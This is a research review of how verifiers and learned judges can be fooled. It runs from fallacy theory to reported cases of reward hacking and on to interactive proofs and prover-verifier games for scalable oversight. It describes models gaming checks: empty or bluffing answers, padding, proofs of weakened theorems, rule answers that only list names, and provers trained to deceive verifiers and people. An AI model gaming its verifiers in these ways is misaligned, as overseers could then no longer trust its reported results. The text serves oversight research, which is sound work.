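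Hamblin also described what he called the problem of "nailing" a fallacy. A critic must establish which argument a speaker gave before calling it fallacious. A verse from the Gospel of John illustrates the difficulty. It says that whoever is of God hears God's words, and continues, "ye therefore hear them not, because ye are not of God". The philosopher Rolf George was confident that this argument has only one form, and that the form is invalid, since people who are not of God might also hear the words. Govier (1987), in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, agrees with his reading but points out that it depends on the position of the "therefore". The argument is valid if a reader takes "ye are not of God" as the conclusion.

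### Can anyone prove that an argument is invalid?

Massey went further than Hamblin and argued that no theory of fallacy is possible. *A good argument that bad arguments are bad* (Botting, 2014) reconstructs the reasoning as follows: a fallacy is an invalid argument, and a theory of fallacy would have to provide a formal method for demonstrating the invalidity of every invalid argument in ordinary language, but no formal method can do this.

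The second of these premises comes from the asymmetry thesis. Finocchiaro (2005), in *Asymmetries in Argumentation and Evaluation*, summarises it as the claim that formal logic has techniques for proving arguments valid but none for proving them invalid. We can prove an argument valid by finding just one correct translation that has a valid form in some logical system. To prove it invalid, we would have to show that no correct translation has a valid form in any system, including systems that nobody has invented yet.

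New systems sometimes provide a valid form for an argument that lacked one. "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk" is obviously valid. Yet according to Massey, whom Govier quotes, no one seemed able to give it a valid form in standard logic until Donald Davidson analysed such sentences as statements about events. On Davidson's analysis, the premise means that there was an event that was a walk by John and took place by the river. It follows that there was an event that was a walk by John.

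Massey also argued that an argument with an invalid form can be valid. Affirming the consequent is an invalid form: "if p then q; q; therefore p". If it has rained, the ground is wet, but wet ground doesn't prove that it has rained, because somebody may have used a hose. Massey's example has the same form: if God created something, then God created everything; God created everything; so God created something. This argument is valid because its conclusion follows from the second premise alone, as long as at least one thing exists.

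García calls this a sham because, if the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, the first is superfluous and the argument doesn't really affirm the consequent. He holds that validity belongs to forms, and that every argument with an invalid form is invalid. But he concedes in a footnote that the example is valid in classical logic because of a different form, which is all Massey needs. García's general rule also can't be right. As Davies points out, every argument has the form "something, therefore something". That form is invalid because it has invalid instances, such as "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain", so García's rule would make every argument invalid. Still, two specialists disagree about an argument with two short premises, which suggests there is a lot of room for disagreement about a proof of several pages.

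Other critics looked for forms that do guarantee invalidity. Gary Iseminger found "p or not p, therefore q and not q", whose premise is always true and whose conclusion is always false. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, adds many more, such as "few xs are ys, so this x is a y". These make an argument invalid in what he calls standard cases, which exclude arguments whose premises are logically false or whose conclusions are logically true. Bowles admits that there are other kinds of exception and that he doesn't know how many. So the presence of one of his forms is good reason to suspect that an argument is invalid, but a verifier still needs to check that the case is standard.

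Krabbe's *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?* gives the strongest reply, because it doesn't rely on forms. He takes another of Massey's examples: if Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh is not; Pittsburgh is not the capital; so Harrisburg is. The premises and conclusion are all true, so checking them against the facts doesn't reveal the error. But if Philadelphia were the capital, both premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false. This one imagined situation proves the argument invalid, and no future system of logic could show otherwise without allowing a step from truth to falsehood.

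Counterexamples are the most useful evidence for a verifier, since they are usually short and easy to check. For example, the list that contains only 2 is a counterexample to line 2 of the proof with the minus sign. But a proof can also be bad because it fails to justify a true line, and a true line has no counterexample. When an unproved line might be false, looking for a counterexample can be as hard as solving the original problem.

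Govier questions the link between invalidity and fallacy. An argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid but proves nothing, so a fallacy need not be invalid. Nor is every invalid argument a fallacy, since a good inductive argument is invalid but makes its conclusion probable. She grants that choosing the right translation isn't a formal judgement, but denies that this makes the choice baseless, because people who understand an argument can often tell which features it relies on. According to Botting, Finocchiaro similarly replies that a translation must capture the gist of the argument, and that if such a translation is invalid, so is the argument.

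Botting answers that our best evidence for having captured the gist of an argument is that the translation is valid. When it is invalid, we may have missed something. Replacing logical forms with informal patterns of good reasoning, such as appeals to expert opinion, doesn't help, because an argument that misuses every known pattern might properly use one that nobody has described yet. Botting still thinks a theory of fallacy is possible, because it doesn't need to deliver certainty. An invalid form is evidence that the argument is invalid. That evidence is strong for "Roses are red, so Einstein was a genius", which has so little structure that it is hard to see what valid form it could have, but it may be weak for a longer argument with more structure.

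Davies is more pessimistic. He thinks we can have at most a folklore of fallacies, since an invalid argument may have any form except a valid one. Knowing the folklore is still useful, just as a footballer benefits from knowing the common fouls.

### Where the burden of proof lies

These philosophers all consider a critic who must show that someone's argument is bad. In the dialogue Krabbe describes, the arguer is acquitted if the critic can't bring them to concede the point. A verifier can instead put the burden on the prover by accepting an argument only when it has found adequate support for every step, and rejecting everything else, including arguments it can't classify. It then never has to prove that an argument is invalid, just as a password check doesn't need a list of wrong passwords to reject them.

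Robustness can be defined without a theory of fallacy, because the wrong arguments are all the texts that are not correct arguments. This set is exactly as well defined as the set of correct arguments. It is completely precise for formal proofs, and as precise as the standard s for informal arguments.

The drawback of this asymmetry is that the verifier must sometimes reject good arguments. Before Davidson, a verifier that accepted only arguments with a known valid form would have rejected the argument about the walk by the river. The verifier can accept more good arguments if the prover does more of the work. No program can decide, for every argument in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not"), whether it is valid, but a program can easily check a derivation that the prover has written out in full.

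Most informal arguments leave out steps, so the verifier has to fill the gaps. Davies notes that a reader can make any argument "p, therefore q" valid by supplying the missing premise "if p, then q". Krabbe describes how arguers exploit this. Someone who argues "it is raining, so we won't go out" can always say that the premise "whenever it rains, we don't go out" was understood. Supplying the missing premise is often reasonable in conversation, but a verifier that does this for a deceptive prover will supply whatever the prover left out, including the false claim that P − 1 is always greater than 1. The verifier should fill a gap only with a step that it can establish independently.

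The dispute is a more serious problem for verifiers that accept an argument when they find no mistakes in it. Such a verifier is sound only if it would find a flaw in every wrong argument, and nobody has a description of wrong arguments complete enough to guarantee that. A verifier that checked only for invalid inferences would miss the circular arguments that Govier mentions, as well as arguments that reason validly from a false lemma.

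Botting's idea that invalid forms are evidence rather than proof that an argument is wrong suits ordinary readers, but a prover in training can weaken this evidence. Suppose 30% of submitted arguments are wrong, and a suspicious pattern appears in 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. An argument with the pattern is then 87% likely to be wrong, and one without it is 8% likely to be wrong. If the verifier rejects every argument with the pattern, the prover may learn to write its wrong arguments without it. If everything else stays the same, an argument without the pattern is then 31% likely to be wrong, slightly above the original 30%.

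## What kinds of wrong answers have learned judges and reward models accepted?

A verifier can look for a suspicious pattern only if somebody has already noticed it. Researchers have recorded many wrong answers that verifiers accepted, most of them in ordinary training runs or audits where nobody was trying to deceive the verifier. The cases differ mainly in which part of the answer the verifier didn't check.

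To test their theory of reward hacking on a language model, Moya and colleagues deliberately used a verifier that checked only part of the answer. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table and write out the resulting 12 digits, each a 1 or a 2. The verifier checked only the last pair, so it would reward 1,024 of the 4,096 possible strings, though only one is correct. In the cases below, the gap in the verifier either was not planted for study or copies one that real verifiers have.

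### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many judges, including leading commercial models, accepted answers with no content. The researchers first noticed this failure when an ordinary training run collapsed.

Judges have also accepted answers that have content but lack the essential part. They often score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "derives the formula". *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model in rubric-based training increasingly claimed to meet the rubric even when its answers lacked the requested derivation, and that the judge could still give these answers high scores. In a training run described in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model judged answers to school word problems. The judge's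 scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the answers filled up with meaningless formatting.

A list of fallacies would have missed the empty answer and the stray formatting, because neither contains any reasoning. Any examiner would have thought of bluffing, but could still miss a particular bluff. *OPD Before RL* searched answers for words and phrases that claim correctness, then had a judge regrade the answers that contained them. The other answers kept their scores, so a bluff in unexpected wording would have kept its credit.

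When they regraded the answers, they also required the judge to quote supporting text for every criterion it credited. An empty answer has no text to quote, so it should fail.

### Polish in place of reasoning

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models against process reward models. Rewards rose above 0.9, partly because of style, while accuracy stayed below 4%.

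Some of these weaknesses already have names and would be on a list drawn up today. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions three of them, which are sycophancy (telling readers what they want to hear), self-praise, and a bias towards long answers.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in which language models write and check proofs for open problems. It reports that, during development, models tended to cover the hardest steps with phrases such as "clearly" and to spend pages on routine ones. In one test on problems that needed a lower and an upper bound, the model worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper bound. Models also invented theorems or cited real sources that didn't contain the claimed result. *QED* says a high percentage of citations had one of these faults when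 nothing checked them, even with strong models such as GPT-5.5, but gives no figure.

Every journal referee knows about vague steps and false citations, so both would be on a list of ways to be wrong, but the list helps more with citations. A verifier can check a citation by looking up the source, which takes some work but no mathematical insight. To check whether a step is as clear as the prover claims, the verifier has to carry out the step. QED's verifier rejects words such as "clearly" in steps the prover marks as hard, but a prover can drop the word and still leave the gap.

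### Correct proofs of a different statement

Suppose someone asks for a proof that n² ≥ n for every integer n and receives this answer: "Let n be a positive integer. Then n ≥ 1, and multiplying both sides by n gives n² ≥ n." Every step is valid, but the proof leaves out zero and the negative integers. The claim is also true for them, so no counterexample will reveal the omission.

An and colleagues saw models working on research problems sometimes change a quantifier ("every" or "some"), strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion, restrict the domain, or prove a special case and present it as the theorem. An and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking but don't report how often it happened.

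QED's verifier therefore begins by comparing the original problem, word by word, with the claim that the proof actually establishes, and it rejects the proof if the two differ. This is easy when the prover misstates the theorem at the top, but harder when the prover introduces a restriction halfway through, because the verifier must first work out what the proof has established.

Formal proofs are open to the same error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that proving a weakened formal version of a conjecture doesn't by itself settle the intended one. The intended conjecture can also be unclear. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes that the original wording of Erdős Problem 728 is ambiguous. The solution it records proves a strengthened version, which is interpreted as capturing the intended question. Comparing that version with the original wording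 can't settle whether this interpretation is right.

A list of errors would have included this kind, since Aristotle already counted proving the wrong conclusion among the fallacies. Unlike most entries, this one gives a verifier something definite to check. But it covers as many different errors as there are ways to alter a statement.

### Surplus material that costs nothing

Rubrics usually list what an answer must contain but little of what it must leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined training on medical and science questions. When the judge was weak, the gains in its scores did not appear when a panel of stronger models from other families graded the answers. Stronger judges reduced the problem, but answers still became less factually correct, concise and relevant as they became more complete. Part of the fault therefore lay in the rubric,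 since even a judge that applied it perfectly would have rewarded the added material. The panel was also made up of models, so it may have missed some of the same errors as the judges.

Somebody has to decide which material in a piece of prose is surplus. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can determine this exactly. A language model has to explain why an access policy allows or blocks a request by citing which of ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, are responsible. The features combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out the policy's decision for every combination.

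A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever values the others take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The exact score combines two quantities:

- Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall R is the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites.

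Arunkumar and colleagues treat the score as the explanation's true faithfulness. It is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Late in one run, an explanation cited eight features, although only three determined the decision. If only those three belong to a minimal sufficient reason, precision (P) is 3/8 because three of the eight cited features belong to it, and recall (R) is 1 because all three were cited. The score is then about 0.55 before penalties. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give the explanation full marks.

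Arunkumar and colleagues built seven verifiers, each with a single fault of a kind found in practice. They tested six of them on explanations of known quality before any training, and tested the seventh, a language-model judge, in a similar way after the training runs. Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They trained the same model against each verifier for 150 steps and tracked its true score, which started at 0.731. Where the last column gives two scores for one setting, they come from two runs.

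| Verifier | Its fault | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score (for comparison) | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the cited features | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores surplus features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Scores recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy reading | Misreads each feature with probability 5%, 15% or 30% | 0.043, 0.143, 0.308 | 5%: 0.821; 15%: 0.678, 0.648; 30%: 0.641 |
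| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.023 to 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 (measured after the training runs, on the training policies) | 0.865 |

At the end of its first run, the sufficiency verifier gave a score of 0.940 on 96 test cases from policies not used in training. True faithfulness on those cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. During training, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, while the average length fell from 65 words to 57. The recall-only verifier encouraged the same padding with extra cited features and gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

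The outcome-only verifier failed differently, because the model soon stated the right decision every time. All its answers then earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The verifiers with the outdated policy and the coarse categories did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score, but they usually ranked two explanations correctly, and this kind of training depends mostly on the ranking.

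Arunkumar and colleagues approximate the true score lost, compared with exact training, as β · s · u, where s is the selection error on the training policies and u is the share of steps that produced any learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. The researchers think overrating does more harm because it rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, whereas underrating mostly wastes good examples.

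They had informally expected the language-model judge to be hacked too, because it overrated the model's first explanations. The judge did no measurable harm in its one run. But it only had to identify which features a short text cited, which is much easier than judging whether an argument is sound. A program did the rest of the scoring.

The experiments used one family of tasks and models of about four billion parameters. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten runs with a second implementation, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. The constants in the formula did not hold in the second implementation either, although overrating still did more harm than underrating. When tested on real public policies, the model that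 had learned to pad kept padding and earned the highest overall score, because citing nearly everything scores well on those policies. Even an exact score can fail to reveal padding if it combines precision and recall into one number.

Arunkumar and colleagues predicted before the run that explanations would be padded with more cited features, a trick they call "already folklore". A check for overlong answers would still have missed it, because the explanations got shorter. An expected error may also fail to appear. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a reward for writing at least three lines of working, which seemed to invite blank or useless lines. On 1,319 school word problems, correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51 on average) and a higher share of lines with arithmetic, which simple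 padding would not produce. The audit looked for only this trick, and the paper acknowledges that subtler ones remain possible.

### Answers that fit the given cases but not the rule

A verifier that tests an answer on examples can also miss that the answer works only for those examples. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains. The verifier accepted the list because it checked only whether the answer gave each train the right direction. Subtler answers had the form of a rule but still referred to particular cars by name.

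Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming every train and car while keeping colours and other properties the same. This breaks an answer that lists names but doesn't affect a real rule. Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the original check and failed the renamed one, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none when set to reason briefly, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Most of these answers came on the harder tasks.

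They found no such answers from models that, as far as is known, had not been trained with verifiable rewards. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to this training, though they had to assume which training methods the GPT models' developer used. But two of the three openly documented models that had received this training also gave no such answers. The third, OLMo-3.1, gave 13 and had received more of the training than its predecessor.

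Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. In the first copy, the scores on the two checks began to separate around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The renamed check rejects answers that depend on names, but it can't catch a rule that fits accidental properties of the listed trains, because renaming leaves those properties unchanged.

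Test suites for computer programs can also accept wrong answers. A suite runs a program on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones, so a wrong program passes if it is right on those inputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan in which between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks examined in two public collections accepted at least one wrong solution.

Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks, using each of two test suites in turn. The small suite had about three tests per task, and the larger one had about a hundred more for each. Of the answers rewarded under the small suite, 8.82% failed the larger one. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and confirmed that 47.57% were really wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how they were run.

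An audit that took little compute predicted which tasks would produce false rewards. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the small test suite failed the larger one. The rank correlation between this share and the false rewards during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. On the tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

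The false rewards did little measurable harm. After 400 steps, the model trained on the larger suite did only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks, and Zhang puts the upper bound on the difference at 0.75 points. The share of false rewards didn't grow, even when Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps. Before training, the models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs.

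False rewards may have grown in the train puzzle experiment and not in the programming one because listing names is a single habit that works on every train puzzle, so rewarding it on one puzzle encourages it on all the others. The wrong programs had less in common. In the largest persistent group, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and training.

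A list could cover the errors in both experiments with one entry, "fits the examples but not the rule". This kind of error is familiar, because machine learning has always had to deal with models that memorise their data. Yet people commonly check a rule only against its examples, partly because the same correct rule can be written in many ways. For the programs, the entry would also cover a different bug in each case, and a verifier would still have to find each bug.

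### Errors that the first audit missed

To find all these errors, researchers needed a second check stricter than the verifier, such as an exact calculation, renamed trains, extra tests or a mathematician's opinion. The training record alone would not have revealed them, for the reasons Moya and colleagues give. An error that passes both checks goes unnoticed, so the kinds found so far partly reflect which second checks researchers could build.

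Even a good audit can miss errors of a kind it was designed to find. Zhang's training runs later exposed wrong answers on 74 tasks that had passed the first audit. The audit missed them because it drew too few samples, even though the tasks were short and a program could run every answer. The space of written proofs is much larger, and checking one sample can take a mathematician days.

Wrong answers from stronger models may also be harder to recognise. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the small suite. DeepSeek ranked a correct program above a wrong one about 89% of the time when a weak model had written them, but 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. A second judge did no better on the programs DeepSeek had written, so DeepSeek's bias towards its own work is probably not the main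 explanation. The test covered only two judges and one collection of short tasks.

The most encouraging result is from QED, which accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs with GPT-5.5 as the verifier. Experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. If we treat the 17 as independent, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. The prover read the verifier's reports between attempts, but nobody had trained it to produce proofs the verifier would accept.

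## How do interactive proofs stay sound against every prover, and does this carry over to learned verifiers?

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions, usually chosen at random, and a theorem bounds the probability that any prover can get a false claim accepted. The verifier therefore doesn't need to know what wrong arguments look like. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the idea in 1985.

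Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition. Let X be a set of claims and S the true ones among them. A prover p and a verifier v exchange messages about a claim x until v accepts or rejects. Together they form a valid proof system for S if completeness and soundness hold in the following form:

- Completeness: if x is in S, then v accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c after talking to p.
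- Soundness: if x is not in S, then v rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s after talking to any prover p′.

The two error rates must add up to less than 1. A verifier that ignored the claim and accepted 30% of the time would have ε_c = 0.7 and ε_s = 0.3, which add up to 1, so this condition excludes it.

The soundness condition applies to every prover p′, which can be any function from the messages so far to the next reply, with unlimited computing power. It therefore covers every lie, fallacy and trick without describing any of them. But the condition concerns whether the claim is true, not whether the argument for it is good. If x is true, v may accept it after a meaningless conversation and still be sound. So an interactive proof can establish a conclusion without v assessing the reasoning behind it.

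### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check the multiplication of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a prover submits a wrong product C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier does the following:

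1. It tosses a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and accepts only if the two answers match.

Two coins have four possible outcomes:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
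| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |

A single test therefore misses this error half the time, and it misses no wrong product, of any size, more often than that. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry D_ij in row i, column j. The test compares A(Br) with Cr, so it passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is D_ij · r_j plus terms that depend on the other coins. For any fixed values of the other coins, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D_ij, so at most one value of r_j can make it zero. The coin for r_j is fair, so the test passes with probability at most 1/2.

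If the test is run twenty times with new coin flips each time, the probability that every run misses the error is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, each test takes about 3 million multiplications, so twenty take about 60 million, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices by the standard method.

### Why random questions expose a fixed error

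Freivalds' check works only if the prover commits to C before the verifier picks r at random. A prover that could predict r = (1, 0) could submit the wrong product above and pass every time. A learned verifier that reads an argument and returns a score usually makes no random challenge, so once a prover has learned in training how the verifier scores, it can predict the whole test.

The check also relies on algebra, which ensures that a single wrong entry changes the answer for at least half of all possible challenges. Random spot checks without this structure are much weaker. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule violates at least one of its J requirements, checking one at random exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J. For a schedule that violates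 one of 200 requirements, that is 0.5%. To be certain of finding the conflict, the organiser would have to check all 200.

Algebra can give many other proofs the property that makes Freivalds' check work. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. The theorem applies to NP, the class of claims that have short proofs a program can check. The prover can rewrite any such proof in a form that a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. The verifier accepts a false claim less than half the time, and after σ runs the chance of accepting one falls below 2^−σ.

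We can rewrite a formal proof in this way because a program defines which steps are correct. For an informal argument, no program computes c, so we have nothing to translate into algebra. Replacing the plus sign in Euclid's proof with a minus sign makes only one line false, and nobody knows how to choose a random question about ordinary prose that would expose any such change half the time.

### Training a prover and a verifier as opponents

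Anil and colleagues designed prover-verifier games in the hope that training could find a sound verifier for informal arguments, even if nobody can write one. The prover earns reward when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth, and the verifier earns reward for the right answer. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the spot that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

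Anil and colleagues showed that the order of play matters. They looked for equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy:

- If the verifier sees the problem before it chooses a strategy, it can choose to give the right answer every time and ignore the prover. The result is useless on the next problem.
- If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information about the answer.
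- If both choose at once, the verifier may ignore the prover, and neither can start a useful protocol alone.
- If the verifier commits first and the problem appears afterwards, every equilibrium is complete and sound.

The last result assumes that a complete and sound verifier exists among those the game can choose from.

Kirchner and colleagues used a similar game to train language models on school word problems. The same model played two provers. The helpful prover was rewarded for right answers that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover was rewarded for wrong answers that convinced it. Each round trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against that verifier. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in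 which the verifier commits first.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive them. These attacks needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth, some attacks still worked until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover, however, did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a prover similar to the verifier can predict its mistakes more easily, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

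In the main result, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on, and the deceptive prover's work less accurately. The second finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but if it holds, training against a small verifier also teaches the deceptive prover to mislead people.

Making solutions easy to check also made the model less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss of accuracy by training one model, the solver, only to get right answers and another, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was 56.9% for the translated solutions, 57.0%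 for the solver's own solutions, and 22.3% for solutions from an ordinary prover-verifier game. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover may also have scored low because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They report two rounds of training and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Where the equilibrium theorems stop applying

Kim and Lee also prove that an equilibrium of their game is complete and sound, and their proof shows what the theorem requires. It runs roughly as follows:

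1. Some verifier makes no mistakes in the game, because a perfect classifier of right and wrong solutions would make none. So at an equilibrium, the verifier that commits first makes none either.
2. Suppose this verifier isn't sound. Then some wrong solution z gets a score above zero.
3. The deceptive translator could earn more reward by submitting z.
4. So the translator isn't playing its best strategy, and the game isn't at an equilibrium after all.

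Step 1 assumes that the verifier can be a perfect classifier. A real verifier is a neural network of limited size and may be unable to represent one.

Step 3 assumes that the deceptive translator will find z if z exists. In training, it finds only what its search reaches. If it never submits z, the verifier is never penalised for accepting z, and training can stabilise without removing the flaw. The theorem does not apply to such a verifier, because the game has not reached an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match their theorem's assumptions, and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against all deceptive provers in a family of models. Their 8,000 steps without a successful attack are therefore the same kind of evidence as a failed attack on an image classifier.

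Hammond and Adam-Day found a further problem with the theorem of Anil and colleagues, which restricts the strategies that both players may use. They show that without these restrictions, an equilibrium of the game may not be a valid proof system, even for a problem that has one, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day propose training on the worst-case error instead of the average. If a verifier always accepts one particular wrong program out of 10,000 and judges the rest correctly, its average error is 0.01% but its worst-case error is 100%. They prove that if a problem has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form one exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium of the worst-case game in which the verifier commits first. But nobody can calculate the worst-case error over all inputs from a finite set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions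 under which low average error on the examples also ensures low worst-case error, but note that these conditions do not always hold.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The two best protocols, which let the verifier question one or two provers, improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each protocol ten times on every test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. This finds programs that the verifier consistently gets wrong, but only among the test programs and with the provers they had trained. They warn that the protocols lack the strong guarantees of complexity theory when the prover and verifier are both neural networks, and that nobody should treat them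 as a guarantee of safety.

In another of their experiments, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of points and lines were the same apart from the names of the points. Here it learned to interact with the prover much more successfully, and after training it recognised matching networks almost perfectly. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the task has a simple solution: the verifier picks a random point in one network and asks the prover for a similar point in the other. Protocols in which the verifier couldn't send messages could not use this solution and did not improve. As in Freivalds' check, the structure of the problem provided a useful random question.

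### Verifiers with a known bound

Amit and colleagues keep the full guarantee by training only the prover. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a person writes the verifier by hand, and the trained "self-proving model" must convince it of each answer. If the training goes badly, the model will fail to prove some correct answers. But because the verifier is sound against every prover, it still won't accept wrong answers more often than its error bound allows. Proof assistants provide the same kind of protection for formal proofs. The drawback is that somebody must already know a sound verifier for the task.

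Zhang and colleagues set out what a less formal check would have to achieve. In their protocol, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim and accepts the claim after enough checks have passed. The protocol requires a limit on the probability that any one check passes a false claim, whatever the model has said so far. Even a weak limit is enough, because if each check passes a false claim at most 90% of the time, the chance that a false claim passes 44 checks in a row is below 1%. But each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because an honest model may answer badly or a tired person may make a mistake.

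A language model can carry out the checks only if it meets this limit against every prover. Zhang and colleagues ran two tests in which one model defended wrong answers and another judged them. The judge rejected most of the wrong answers in both tests, but another prover might persuade the judge more often, so these results don't establish the bound that the theorem requires. They also may not apply to harder questions, because a model judging near the edge of its competence can lose both soundness and completeness, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026).

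### Human judgement as an oracle

Many questions depend on human judgement and have no exact specification from which to write a verifier. Theorists therefore treat the judgement as an oracle, which the verifier can query but cannot inspect. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. An expert could check the report by reading all the records, but this would be expensive. The aim is a verifier that needs only a few expert judgements.

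A theorem about such a verifier has to hold for any oracle, a property called relativization, because nobody has a formula for human judgement that a proof could use. This rules out the best-known result on interactive proofs, Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that they cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The standard proof turns the computation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking a random point will probably expose a false one. The proof doesn't work for an arbitrary oracle because the oracle has no such polynomial.

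The difficulty extends beyond that proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why efficient verification is impossible for arbitrary computations that use an oracle. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Suppose a company has 1,000 records, an expert can say whether any one of them shows a violation, and the prover claims that none does. If exactly one does, the prover can tell the truth about the other 999. A verifier who asks the expert about 20 random records has a 2% chance of finding the lie. Algebra can't help, because the expert's opinion of one record implies nothing about the others.

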